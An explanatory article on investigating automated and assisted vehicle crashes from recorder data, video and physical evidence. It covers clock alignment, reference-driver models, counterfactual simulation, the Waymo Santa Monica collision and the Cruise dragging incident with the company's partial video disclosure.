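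Investigators usually count time backwards from the impact because most sources register it, though not all at the same instant. A camera shows first contact, while an EDR starts counting when its crash-detection software reaches a set threshold. If that happens 20 milliseconds after contact, a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has moved 40 centimetres. This seldom matters, but a difference between two devices' clocks can matter much more.

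Suppose an ADS log shows a car travelling at 20 m/s, starting to brake at 12:00:08.0 and hitting an obstacle at 12:00:10.0. To find where the braking began, the investigator measures the car's position in the security-camera frame stamped 12:00:08.0. The car is 32 metres from the point of impact.

However, the camera's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead of the car's, so the frame shows the car 0.3 seconds before it braked, when it was 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres further back. Braking began 26 metres from the impact.

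Calculating the stopping distance reveals the mistake. The log shows the car slowing at 7 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in v²/2a = 400/14, or 28.6 metres. If it had started braking 32 metres away, it would have stopped before reaching the obstacle. An investigator who trusted both clocks might wrongly conclude that the brakes were weaker than the log indicated.

To correct for the difference between the camera's clock and the log's, an investigator looks for an event that both devices captured. Suppose the log puts the impact at 12:00:10.0 and the camera frame showing contact is stamped 12:00:10.3. The investigator then subtracts 0.3 seconds from every camera time. If the log takes ten samples a second, this correction could be wrong by about a tenth of a second, or 2 metres of travel at 20 metres per second.

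An investigator cannot tell from a single shared event whether one clock runs faster than the other. If the investigator assumes 25 frames a second but the camera recorded 24, then 250 frames last 10.4 seconds instead of 10. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels about 8 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds. A second shared event, some seconds before the impact, would allow the investigator to detect the error.

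The event that investigators use to align the recordings also matters. If they match the brake lights in the video to the brake entry in the log, they can no longer use the video to confirm when braking began.

In Philadelphia, the car's data put the crash at 3:16 a.m. and the police report put it at 3:20. The NTSB used the car's time. The driver's phone records included a five-second outgoing call at 3:07, nine minutes before the crash by one clock and 13 by the other, so the discrepancy made little difference. A call at 3:16 could have changed the account of what she was doing. The NTSB also matched the timestamps in Ford's remote data to those in the driver-monitoring module and found that the last warning to look at the road came 26 seconds before impact.

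### Placing the car on the road

Investigators survey the scene to measure everything in one set of coordinates. The California Highway Patrol's *Multidisciplinary Accident Investigation Team (MAIT) Report* (2026), on a crash involving a police Ford and a Tesla Model 3, includes a satellite survey alongside the recorder reports from both vehicles.

An EDR does not record coordinates, so the investigator works back from the point of impact, calculating distance from the recorded speeds and direction from the steering angle or yaw rate. A constant error of one degree in direction shifts the car's calculated position 0.9 metres sideways over 50 metres, enough to put it on the wrong side of a lane line. An ADS log may already contain map positions, but the investigator still has to match kerbs or lamp posts in the log to the same objects in the survey.

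Investigators use physical traces to establish the starting point for a reconstruction and to check the recorder's data. In San Antonio, the NTSB found two short parallel tyre marks in the middle of the lane, which appeared to have been left by tyres pressed against the road by a heavy downward force at impact. The Honda's spare wheel had left a print on the Ford's hood. When investigators lined up laser scans of the two wrecks, the damage matched with the Ford's front under the Honda's rear.

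The distance the Ford travelled after impact provides a rough check on its recorded delta-V. The airbag module recorded a speed of 74.7 mph (120 km/h) at impact and a delta-V of 34.2 mph, so the Ford would have left the collision at 40.5 mph, or 18.1 m/s. It came to rest 167 feet (51 metres) away, so it must have slowed at an average of 18.1² / (2 × 51), or 3.2 m/s², which is plausible for a damaged car with two tyres leaving marks. If the true delta-V had been only 10 mph, the Ford would have had to slow at 8.2 m/s², more than locked wheels can normally achieve on dry asphalt. The check rules out a gross error but is too rough to distinguish a delta-V of 34 mph from one of 30 mph.

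Some traces at a scene may belong to another crash. In Philadelphia, curved tyre marks began just beyond where the Ford came to rest. They led to a barrier and then to a Hyundai, whose driver had swerved around the stationary cars shortly before the Ford arrived. An investigator who did not follow the marks could have taken them as evidence of a loss of control that the Ford's recorder had missed.

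Video can reduce the uncertainty considerably. *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles* (Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues, 2020) describes a collision between a car and a motorcycle in a 30 km/h zone. The distance the rider was thrown gave the motorcycle's speed only to within about 10 km/h. The car's stored video gave a much clearer account and revealed that a passing Volkswagen had blocked the view, which no physical trace could have shown. The paper recommends checking the car's calculated distances and speeds against its video, corrected for lens distortion, and a precise 3D survey.

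The investigator should then state how far off each result could be. In the clock example, suppose the clocks typically introduce an error of 2 metres, measuring the camera image 0.3 metres, and locating the impact 0.2 metres. If these errors are independent, the combined error is √(2² + 0.3² + 0.2²), which is still about 2 metres. A better survey would barely reduce it, so the investigator should look for a better clock match instead. Errors that always go in the same direction, such as wheel slip during braking, need a separate correction.

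### When two sources agree

Two logs can agree and both be wrong if they take their data from the same source. If wheel slip makes a car travelling at 80 km/h register as 68, the EDR and the ADS log may both store 68 km/h, and so would a third log using the same wheel-speed signal. Their agreement shows that each recorded the signal correctly, but it doesn't confirm the car's actual speed.

Independent measurements are more useful because they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. If two instruments each have a typical random error of 2 km/h, the average of their readings has a typical error of 2/√2, or about 1.4 km/h. Averaging two copies of the same reading leaves the error at 2 km/h.

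Investigators need to trace each recorded figure back to the sensor that produced it. If wheel slip causes an error in the wheel speed reading, an accelerometer or a camera would not share that error unless the software had used the wheel speed to correct that sensor's output.

The Philadelphia crash produced several figures for the Ford's speed, two of them calculated here from the NTSB's data.

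| Source | Speed | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Airbag module** | 72.4 mph | The car's speed signal at impact |
| **BlueCruise module** | 72.3 mph | Probably the same signal |
| **Camera and radar** | 67–89 mph | Distance to the stationary car ahead, which fell from 15 to 8 metres in 0.2 seconds |
| **Accelerometers in both cars** | About 76 mph | The Ford's loss of 39.8 mph plus the struck car's gain of 36 mph |
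| **Automatic emergency call** | 64 mph | The car's speed signal, at an uncertain moment |
| **Ford's driver** | No more than 64 mph | Her own estimate |
| **Another driver** | 80 mph | Her estimate when the Ford overtook her earlier |

The near-perfect match between the two modules adds little support for 72 mph, because both recorded the same wheel speed. The camera and radar give a wide range, apparently because the module rounded distances to whole metres, but they measured the closing gap without relying on the wheels. The accelerometer figure assumes that the two cars were moving at about the same speed after the impact. It is rough, because the two delta-Vs peaked at different moments and the struck car, a Hyundai Elantra, also hit a Toyota Prius in front of it. Even so, these figures support 72 mph better than the match between the modules does.

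### When sources disagree

The emergency call's 64 mph and the higher recorded speed probably describe different moments, so the investigator does not have to average them or reject either, even though the driver's estimate matches the lower figure. The NTSB thinks the car may have captured the 64 mph figure shortly after the crash. This is plausible, since the BlueCruise module's reading had already fallen to 68.5 mph 0.2 seconds after impact.

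For the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the module recorded that the driver was looking at the road ahead and rated her as attentive, with high confidence. A photograph it saved two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The module had recorded the direction of her gaze correctly but had only inferred her attention from it. The NTSB found that the driver-monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same line of sight, and concluded that she was probably using her phone.

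The San Antonio module also rated the driver as attentive, although its own data show that he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the last five. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the system's distraction timer. Investigators should rely on the recorded glances in such a case, because the rating mainly reflects how Ford designed the timer.

The Elantra's EDR recorded a fastened seat belt, although the driver was getting out when the Ford hit the car. Police photographs showed the belt buckled and stretched tight across an empty seat, so the buckle sensor was right.

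Laboratory work can also settle a disagreement between witnesses and physical evidence. Neither the Ford's driver nor a driver who narrowly avoided the Honda in San Antonio recalled seeing any lights on it. Police video showed the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash, but not whether they had been on before it. The NTSB examined the tail-light bulbs and found a stretched filament. A hot filament stretches under a sudden jolt, so that bulb was lit at impact, although investigators could not tell whether it was working as a brake light or a parking light.

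### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, left its lane, entered the paved triangle between the highway and an exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver, who was using Autopilot, died. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS.

The car's data covered its motion and much of the driver's interaction with it. According to the logs summarised in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020), Autopilot had been on continuously for nearly 19 minutes, during which the car gave two visual warnings and one audible warning about hands off the wheel. Autopilot had detected no steering torque from the driver for about six seconds before impact, and there was no sign of braking or evasive steering.

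Investigators reviewed 15 days of logs from earlier trips, which helped explain the steering. They found that on 27 February, Autopilot had turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards the same triangle. Two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020) reports a similar episode four days before the crash.

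The driver's family said he had also told his wife and brother that the car veered towards the barrier on his way to work. His complaints are corroboration because they did not come from the logs. Data from one trip could show that the car steered left, but not that it had a recurring problem at that place.

The evidence of distraction came from phone records rather than the car's data. KQED's *Apple Engineer Killed in Tesla Crash Had Previously Complained About Autopilot* reports that records from the driver's iPhone suggested he may have been using it before the crash. The phone company's records showed data use while the car was moving, including a transmission less than a minute before impact, but could not identify what had caused it. Because an app can transmit data without anyone touching the phone, the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving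 Automation* says that the distraction was "likely" from a game on the phone.

Investigators used road-maintenance records to explain why the impact was so severe. A crash cushion should have protected the end of the barrier, but a Toyota Prius had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier. The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) found that the highway patrol had failed to report the damage to the state's transport department. Maintenance workers noticed the damage on 20 March, and a crew replaced the cushion on 26 March, three days after the Tesla hit it.

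The Prius's EDR showed that it had hit the working cushion at over 75 mph, faster than the Tesla, but its driver experienced much smaller forces and survived. A cushion reduces these forces by stopping the car over a longer distance. Stopping from 71 mph over 5 metres takes an average deceleration of about 10 g, compared with 34 g over 1.5 metres.

The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot steering the car into the triangle and to the driver failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor, and found that the damaged cushion had made his injuries worse. The car's data alone could have supported the finding about the steering, but not the findings about the phone and the cushion.

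### What investigators get from recorders in practice

Most investigators have less help than the NTSB. There is little evidence on how well they use recorder data, and much of it comes from the experience of insurers and individual experts.

Kreutner and colleagues report that EDR data agreed well with laboratory instruments in Allianz's crash tests. In the EDR reports Allianz analysed from real crashes, however, the speed before impact was sometimes ambiguous. Data that would help to decide liability, such as whether a turn signal was on, were often missing. An airbag had fired in fewer than 3% of the claims Allianz settled, so most claims may have no locked record.

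Böhm and colleagues give the view of court experts in Germany, where courts increasingly ask manufacturers for additional data and lawyers introduce material from phones, dashcams and surveillance cameras. The experts warn that these sources may contradict one another, making trials longer and costlier and still leaving some doubt. They may be too pessimistic about the contradictions, since disagreements between sources in the Ford crashes revealed limits in individual sensors that investigators would have missed with a single record.

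American police face a similar gap in crashes involving driver assistance, because the federal EDR standard does not require EDRs to record it. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* says the resulting inconsistent data hinders investigations. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended requirements for recording crash data.

### The latest official ADS investigations

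Completed official investigations of ADS crashes are still rare. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two, the Las Vegas shuttle collision of 2017 and the Tempe crash of 2018. The Tempe report, published in 2019, was still the latest. Investigators based its findings mainly on Uber's ADS log, Uber's explanation of its software and video of the safety operator, and used Volvo's recorders to check speed.

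The NTSB was also investigating the two Waymo incidents of January 2026, in Austin and Santa Monica. Its preliminary account of the collision with a pupil, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), uses video from a school's surveillance camera and the vehicle's own cameras. The video shows the girl getting out of the last of five queuing cars and crossing quickly in front of it, into the path of the Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The school's camera may be particularly useful for the moments when the queue hid her from the Waymo.

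A more recent completed inquiry concerns an automated bus in Hachioji, in western Tokyo. On 29 August 2025 the bus was travelling at about 20 km/h when it turned sharply left and hit a tree, slightly injuring three of the 15 people on board. The model had received level 4 approval, but this bus was operating as driver assistance under a driver's supervision, so the case is not quite an ADS crash.

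The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) traces the turn to an old target position. The software was supposed to read new position data every tenth of a second, but because of a design flaw it used data left in memory from 22 seconds earlier. At a steady 20 km/h, that position would have been about 120 metres behind the bus. The system turned the wheels about 25 degrees to the left to steer back toward it. A limit on sudden steering did not apply at such a low speed.

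The software then planned a new path without accounting for the direction the wheels were already pointing. The planned path had no tree on it, so the collision-avoidance function did not activate, and the bus followed a different path into the tree. Investigators needed the system's logs to determine why the bus turned, because the damage could show only where it ended up.

Log analysis and simulation reproduced the fault, which is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the logs alone. The flaw had existed since the software was developed. Planned improvements include a limit on steering commands, an independent collision-avoidance system and a timestamp on the control data so that the software can recognise and reject an old position.

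## Whether the crash could have been avoided

Logs, wreckage and video can show that a car hit a pedestrian at 20 km/h, but not whether a different driver would have avoided her, because they record just one approach, with one set of decisions.

General crash statistics can't show this either. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, apply a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Crash data may show how often early braking prevents collisions. To find out whether it would have prevented one particular collision, an investigator has to hold constant everything that early braking would not have changed, such as the moment the pedestrian stepped off the kerb.

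### Rerunning a crash with one change

Counterfactual simulation starts from a reconstruction of the road, the obstructions and everyone's movements. The investigator changes one thing, such as who was driving or when the car began to brake, and decides how everyone else would have responded. A computer then simulates the changed scene, and the investigator compares the result with the real crash.

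*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used this method to test Apollo, an ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. Zhou started from 143 filmed crashes between passenger cars in China and focused on rear-end collisions. Each reconstruction gave the speeds of both cars, the gap between them and how hard the front car was braking. Apollo then replaced the rear driver, while the front car followed a preset path.

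Zhou recombined the measurements into 60,480 variations to find situations that Apollo could not handle. An investigator can similarly vary each input from a single crash within its margin of error. If the car avoids the collision in nearly every variation, the investigator can be fairly confident that the change would have prevented the crash.

A preset path is reasonable for the front car in a rear-end collision, because its driver is mostly responding to the road ahead. It is less reasonable for a pedestrian, who may hear the brakes and stop, jump back or run. Zhang and colleagues limit their reruns to about a second after the change, because other people need roughly that long to react. In longer reruns, the investigator also has to model those reactions, which makes the result more speculative.

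Even if a moving pedestrian does not react, they will have gone further if the car arrives later. A child running at 3 m/s covers 60 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, which may be enough to get clear of the car.

### Three drivers and one pedestrian

In an invented case, a car is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 6 metres ahead. The brakes can slow the car at 7 m/s². A driver who reacts after t seconds covers 8t metres at full speed and has 6 − 8t metres left for braking, so the impact speed is

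v = √(8² − 2 × 7 × (6 − 8t))

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Distance left to brake | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3 s** | 2.4 m | 3.6 m | 3.7 m/s (13 km/h) |
| **0.7 s** | 5.6 m | 0.4 m | 7.6 m/s (28 km/h) |
| **1.0 s** | 6 m | None | 8 m/s (29 km/h) |

The formula does not apply to the last row, because the car reaches the pedestrian after 0.75 seconds, before that driver has touched the brake.

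All three drivers hit the pedestrian, so none of them could have avoided the collision from that speed and distance. They could have made it much less severe, and the assessment of an ADS depends on which driver it is compared with. An ADS that hit the pedestrian at 5 m/s would have done much better than a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds and worse than one who reacts in 0.3 seconds.

The conclusion also depends on the accuracy of the reconstruction, because a vehicle's record of another road user's position can easily be a metre out. The driver with the 0.3-second reaction time needs 6.97 metres to stop, and would stop just in time if the pedestrian actually appeared 7 metres ahead.

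The approach speed matters even more. A driver travelling at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) who takes one second to react, the slowest reaction in the table, stops within 6 metres and avoids the pedestrian. The driver with the fastest reaction, approaching at 8 m/s, hits the pedestrian.

### How engineers build a reference driver

A reference driver is a model of how a specified kind of driver would respond to a hazard. UN Regulation 157 includes a "competent and careful" driver that Japan proposed, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023). According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), this driver first lifts off the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s², and then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 7.59 m/s² in 0.6 seconds.

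The same paper derives a simpler model from another paragraph of the regulation. That model brakes at 6 m/s², starting 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a threshold. Both models come from a regulation about motorway driving, so neither is an obvious choice for judging a collision with a child outside a school.

Waymo has its own reference driver, NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, describes NIEON as an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population".

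NIEON's response time varies because people respond sooner when a danger becomes obvious quickly. An analyst marks the first sign that another road user is doing something unexpected, and then the moment when the need to act is clear. A formula that Waymo fitted to real crashes and near-crashes converts the interval between these moments into a response time. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo assumes faster responses to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, than to vehicles, which makes the benchmark stricter.

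NIEON responds by braking, or by braking and swerving. Its braking builds up to 8.3 m/s² in about 0.28 seconds, less than half the time the UN driver takes. The two braking models have the same shape, and *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, calls them similar, but their numbers differ enough to change a result. In the invented case, a driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds hits the pedestrian at 3.7 m/s if the brakes take full effect at once. With NIEON's braking the impact speed is 4.7 m/s, and with the UN driver's it is 6.5 m/s, even without the time spent lifting off the accelerator.

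### Checking the models against people

To validate a reference driver, researchers need to compare it with real drivers, preferably in situations they did not use to build it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a newer model with human data. For a car that closes on the vehicle ahead, it uses published braking times and measurements of how hard people braked on real roads in the United States and Africa. For an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, it uses data from a British simulator study.

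The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it reproduced human behaviour in both situations with the same settings, which is harder than tuning it separately for each. Still, a model that fits the data used to tune it may not predict what people would do in a different kind of crash.

Waymo took NIEON's braking and steering limits mostly from human crashes and near-crashes, but this does not show that the model predicts how people respond in new conflicts. Scanlon and colleagues tested whether Waymo's ADS performs better than NIEON, not how well NIEON predicts human responses.

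An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. Waymo then simulated its ADS in place of drivers in the crashes that suited the test. In 16 simulations, the ADS had to brake or swerve urgently because another road user did something unexpected. The ADS prevented 12 of these 16 collisions, while NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, prevented 10. The researchers estimated that the ADS reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%.

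A difference of two collisions out of 16 is small, and both results come from Waymo's own simulator, although Waymo made the test somewhat harder for its ADS by assuming unusually long computing delays. The study can't establish whether a real attentive driver would also have prevented ten of the crashes.

### Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school. She reported minor injuries. Waymo defended its ADS by comparing it with a reference driver. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", presumably NIEON, a fully attentive human would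 have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

The NTSB confirms the 17 mph figure in its preliminary account but gives no impact speed. It reports that the car came to rest almost immediately after the impact, which is consistent with a low impact speed.

Waymo's post doesn't give reaction times for the car or the modelled human, but the difference can be roughly estimated from the speeds it reports. If both braked in the way Scanlon and colleagues describe for NIEON, the car would have taken about 4.1 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human about 2.1 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human would therefore have started braking about 2 metres later, a distance the car covers in about a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

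A computer quite plausibly reacted a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person would have, but the 14 mph figure is less certain than it looks. The impact speed would have been between 11 and 12 mph if the modelled human had started braking a tenth of a second sooner, and about 16 mph if a tenth of a second later. An analyst could introduce a tenth of a second's difference by deciding that the danger began when the girl's foot appeared instead of when most of her body did.

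### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo's comparison starts too late. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful, competent driver would have responded to the risks of a school drop-off before any child ran out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

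Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge the limitation behind this objection. NIEON copies everything the ADS did before the conflict, including its speed, so that the comparison isolates the emergency response. If Waymo used NIEON this way here, the modelled human also drove past the queue of cars at 17 mph. Waymo's post compares the two drivers "in this same situation" but does not mention that the ADS helped create the situation by choosing the speed.

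A slightly lower speed might have avoided the crash. With the same braking from the same point, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped in about 3.6 metres, roughly half a metre before reaching the girl. Even the modelled human driver, who started braking later, would have stopped in time from 12 mph. These are rough calculations from rounded speeds, and they assume she became visible at the same place.

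She had also nearly crossed the car's path. The queue was on the car's left, and the NTSB puts the contact near the right headlight. If the car had arrived a few tenths of a second later, it might have missed her without stopping.

Nearly every collision becomes avoidable if the investigator assumes a low enough speed, so avoidability alone does not show that the ADS was driving carelessly. Koopman does not say what speed a careful driver would have chosen. Investigators could measure how fast people drive past the same queue on other school mornings, but this would give them a typical speed, which may be faster than a careful one.

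A driver who expected children might also have reacted sooner. In NIEON's response model, the driver starts with an assumption about what will happen and revises it as surprising evidence accumulates. A driver who already suspects that a child may be behind the SUV has less of that assumption to revise. The reference driver for this crash should perhaps, therefore, have a lower speed and a shorter response time than the one Waymo used.

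Koopman raises the same objection to an account from Zoox, another robotaxi company. Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a Zoox vehicle hit a door that the driver of a parked car had just opened. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have noticed someone in the parked car, slowed down and moved over beforehand.

### The speed limit and the federal investigations

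The speed limit is not enough to determine how fast the Waymo should have been going in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph (40 km/h) school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph limit moments earlier.

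That is possible, but the 17 mph speed doesn't prove it. The car had recently turned left from a stop sign, so it may still have been speeding up. It could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently, at about 1 m/s², to 17 mph before braking. The ADS log should contain the answer.

NHTSA (2026) began investigating on 28 January whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. It noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA described the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked too, but the NTSB reported, based on video, that it was in a queue at a stop sign. NHTSA also plans to examine whether the ADS kept to posted speed limits and what it did after the impact.

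According to Waymo's reply to NHTSA, the agency asked for video from at least the 30 seconds before contact, along with the ADS's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. It also requested any relevant simulations and asked how the cars recognise school zones and groups of children. Thirty seconds of video is much better suited to judging whether the crash could have been avoided than the seven seconds of images the UN rules require. A car travelling at 17 mph covers about 230 metres in 30 seconds, so the video should show whether it slowed for the children and the crossing guard.

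Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, but it concerns violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### World models that predict another outcome

Building a scene for counterfactual simulation takes a lot of work, and a world model might eventually do some of it. A world model is an AI model that learns from driving video to predict what a car's camera will record if the car follows a given path. Some developers say their models can show what would have happened on a different path. Waymo, for example, has demonstrated one that replays a recorded drive along another route.

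Zhang and colleagues show why the usual way of using such a model does not answer the question. The user gives the model the new path and the video from before the change, but not the rest of the log. In Santa Monica, video that ended just before the girl appeared would show only a queue of cars. In most such scenes no child runs out, so the model would probably generate an uneventful drive. A careless investigator might then conclude that braking early would have prevented the collision, even though the generated drive had no child in it.

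In the paper's notation, the model samples from p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the future video, H is the history before the change and a′ is the new path. A counterfactual prediction samples from p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺), where Y_a′ is the video the new path would have produced and F⁺ is what the car actually recorded afterward. The two distributions differ whenever F⁺ contains something that H did not reveal, such as a child hidden behind an SUV.

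The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator that can repeat a scene exactly, to check predictions against a known outcome. They created 186 cases in which a car pulled out of a side street, cut in or braked ahead. For each case they recorded the original drive, a new path with the same event, and that new path without the event. The world models had to predict one second of video.

A score of 0 means the prediction resembled the version without the event, and 1 means it matched the correct version. The table shows scores from one of the two image-comparison models the researchers used.

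| Event | Vista, earlier video only | Vista, full log | DrivingWorld, earlier video only | DrivingWorld, full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car emerges from side street** | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| **Car cuts in** | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| **Car ahead brakes** | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| **All cases** | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Given only the earlier video, Vista and DrivingWorld both produced smooth, convincing footage of the wrong events. In the examples shown, neither model included the car from the side street. When another car should have cut in, Vista removed it and DrivingWorld left it in its original lane.

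To use the full log, the researchers estimated the distance to everything visible in the later frames and turned those frames into coloured 3D points. They moved the viewpoint to where the camera would have been on the new path, and the world model filled in whatever the original camera had not captured. This also brought the images closer to the correct ones, with the error on a standard measure of visual difference falling from 0.423 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.291 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld.

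These results are a clear improvement, but the score of 0.70 measures how similar the images look, not how often the prediction was right. A car half a metre out of place might barely affect the score, yet in Santa Monica that distance could have decided whether the car touched the girl. The test also used simulated video, changed only the car's speed along its original path and did not include reactions from anyone else.

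The world model can only produce a guess about anything the camera didn't record. It might generate either an empty road or another car behind a parked bus. A slower Waymo would have passed the SUV at a different moment, and a world model might have to generate the view behind the SUV that the Waymo's cameras would have recorded. For now, an investigator who needs an impact speed would do better to measure the scene and calculate the stopping distance.

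## Who holds the record, and whether it is complete

The speeds in Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision presumably came from a log that Waymo itself holds. Anyone who relies on such a log needs to know whether anyone has altered it since the vehicle recorded it (authenticity), whether anything relevant is missing (completeness), whether people other than its holder can obtain it (accessibility), and whether those people can work out what the stored values mean (interpretability).

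A crash record can be authentic without being complete or accessible. A ten-second clip from a longer video may be authentic but leave out the collision. A complete log on a manufacturer's server is no use to an injured cyclist who cannot obtain or decode it. Two well-documented American disputes over crash data were mainly about missing footage and access rather than altered measurements.

### What the Cruise car recorded

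On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) later filed two commissioned reports with a California regulator: an investigation of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and a partly redacted engineering analysis by Exponent. Exponent used the ADS log to time events near the impact to a hundredth of a second.

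| Time from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| **−38.3 s** | Lidar detects the woman, and the ADS correctly classifies her as a pedestrian |
| **−2.9 s** | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph (28 km/h) in the next lane |
| **−0.78 s** | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| **−0.25 s** | The ADS commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| **0 s** | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
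| **1.78 s** | First stop |
| **1.83 s** | The car moves off again, and later reaches 7.7 mph |
| **5.8 s** | A mismatch between the wheel speeds makes the car begin an immediate stop |
| **8.8 s** | Final stop |

The ADS tracked the woman correctly until shortly after the Nissan hit her. It predicted her path and the Nissan's to check whether either would cross its own, but did not check whether they might collide with each other. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking only if the brake command had come by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Exponent adds in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This appears to conflict with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline.

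The dragging resulted from errors after the impact. Just before contact, the lidars used for collision detection picked up only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The ADS therefore placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact. The ADS was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to look for a better place to stop. Exponent thinks an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have continued without checking.

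An EDR would probably not have saved data from this collision, and any data it did save would have ended before the dragging began. The images that the new UN rules require would cover most of the dragging, but if the trigger came at contact, they would end 1.8 seconds before the car finally stopped.

### What Cruise showed to officials

Cruise made several versions of the video within hours. The main ones differed in where they ended.

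| Video | What it shows | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| **14 seconds** | Both impacts, but not the dragging | Police, on the night |
| **21 seconds** | A slowed-down version that stops around the Cruise car's impact | Reporters |
| **45 seconds, nine cameras** | The whole sequence, including the dragging | City transport, police and fire officials the next day; NHTSA, as a file, that afternoon; the state licensing agency, according to most Cruise staff present |

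Police let Cruise take the car, which held the best evidence, from the scene instead of impounding it. In exchange, they received a copy of the 14-second video, which left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging that night, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished processing the rest of the data.

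More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging by the time Cruise briefed officials that day. NHTSA had asked by email how the car moved after the impact and whether the ADS or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. According to notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting, its deputy general counsel considered the second movement the "biggest issue candidly." At the briefing, a Cruise manager played the video over a faulty home internet connection. At least two participants recalled that he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full file less than three hours later.

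People who attended the briefing for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, disagree about how much of the video they saw. The DMV says it ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees remember seeing the full version, but one agrees with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer and found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but they could not determine which version he had played. Quinn Emanuel thinks it was probably the full one, though connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it all.

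Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The log shows a stop of only about a twentieth of a second.

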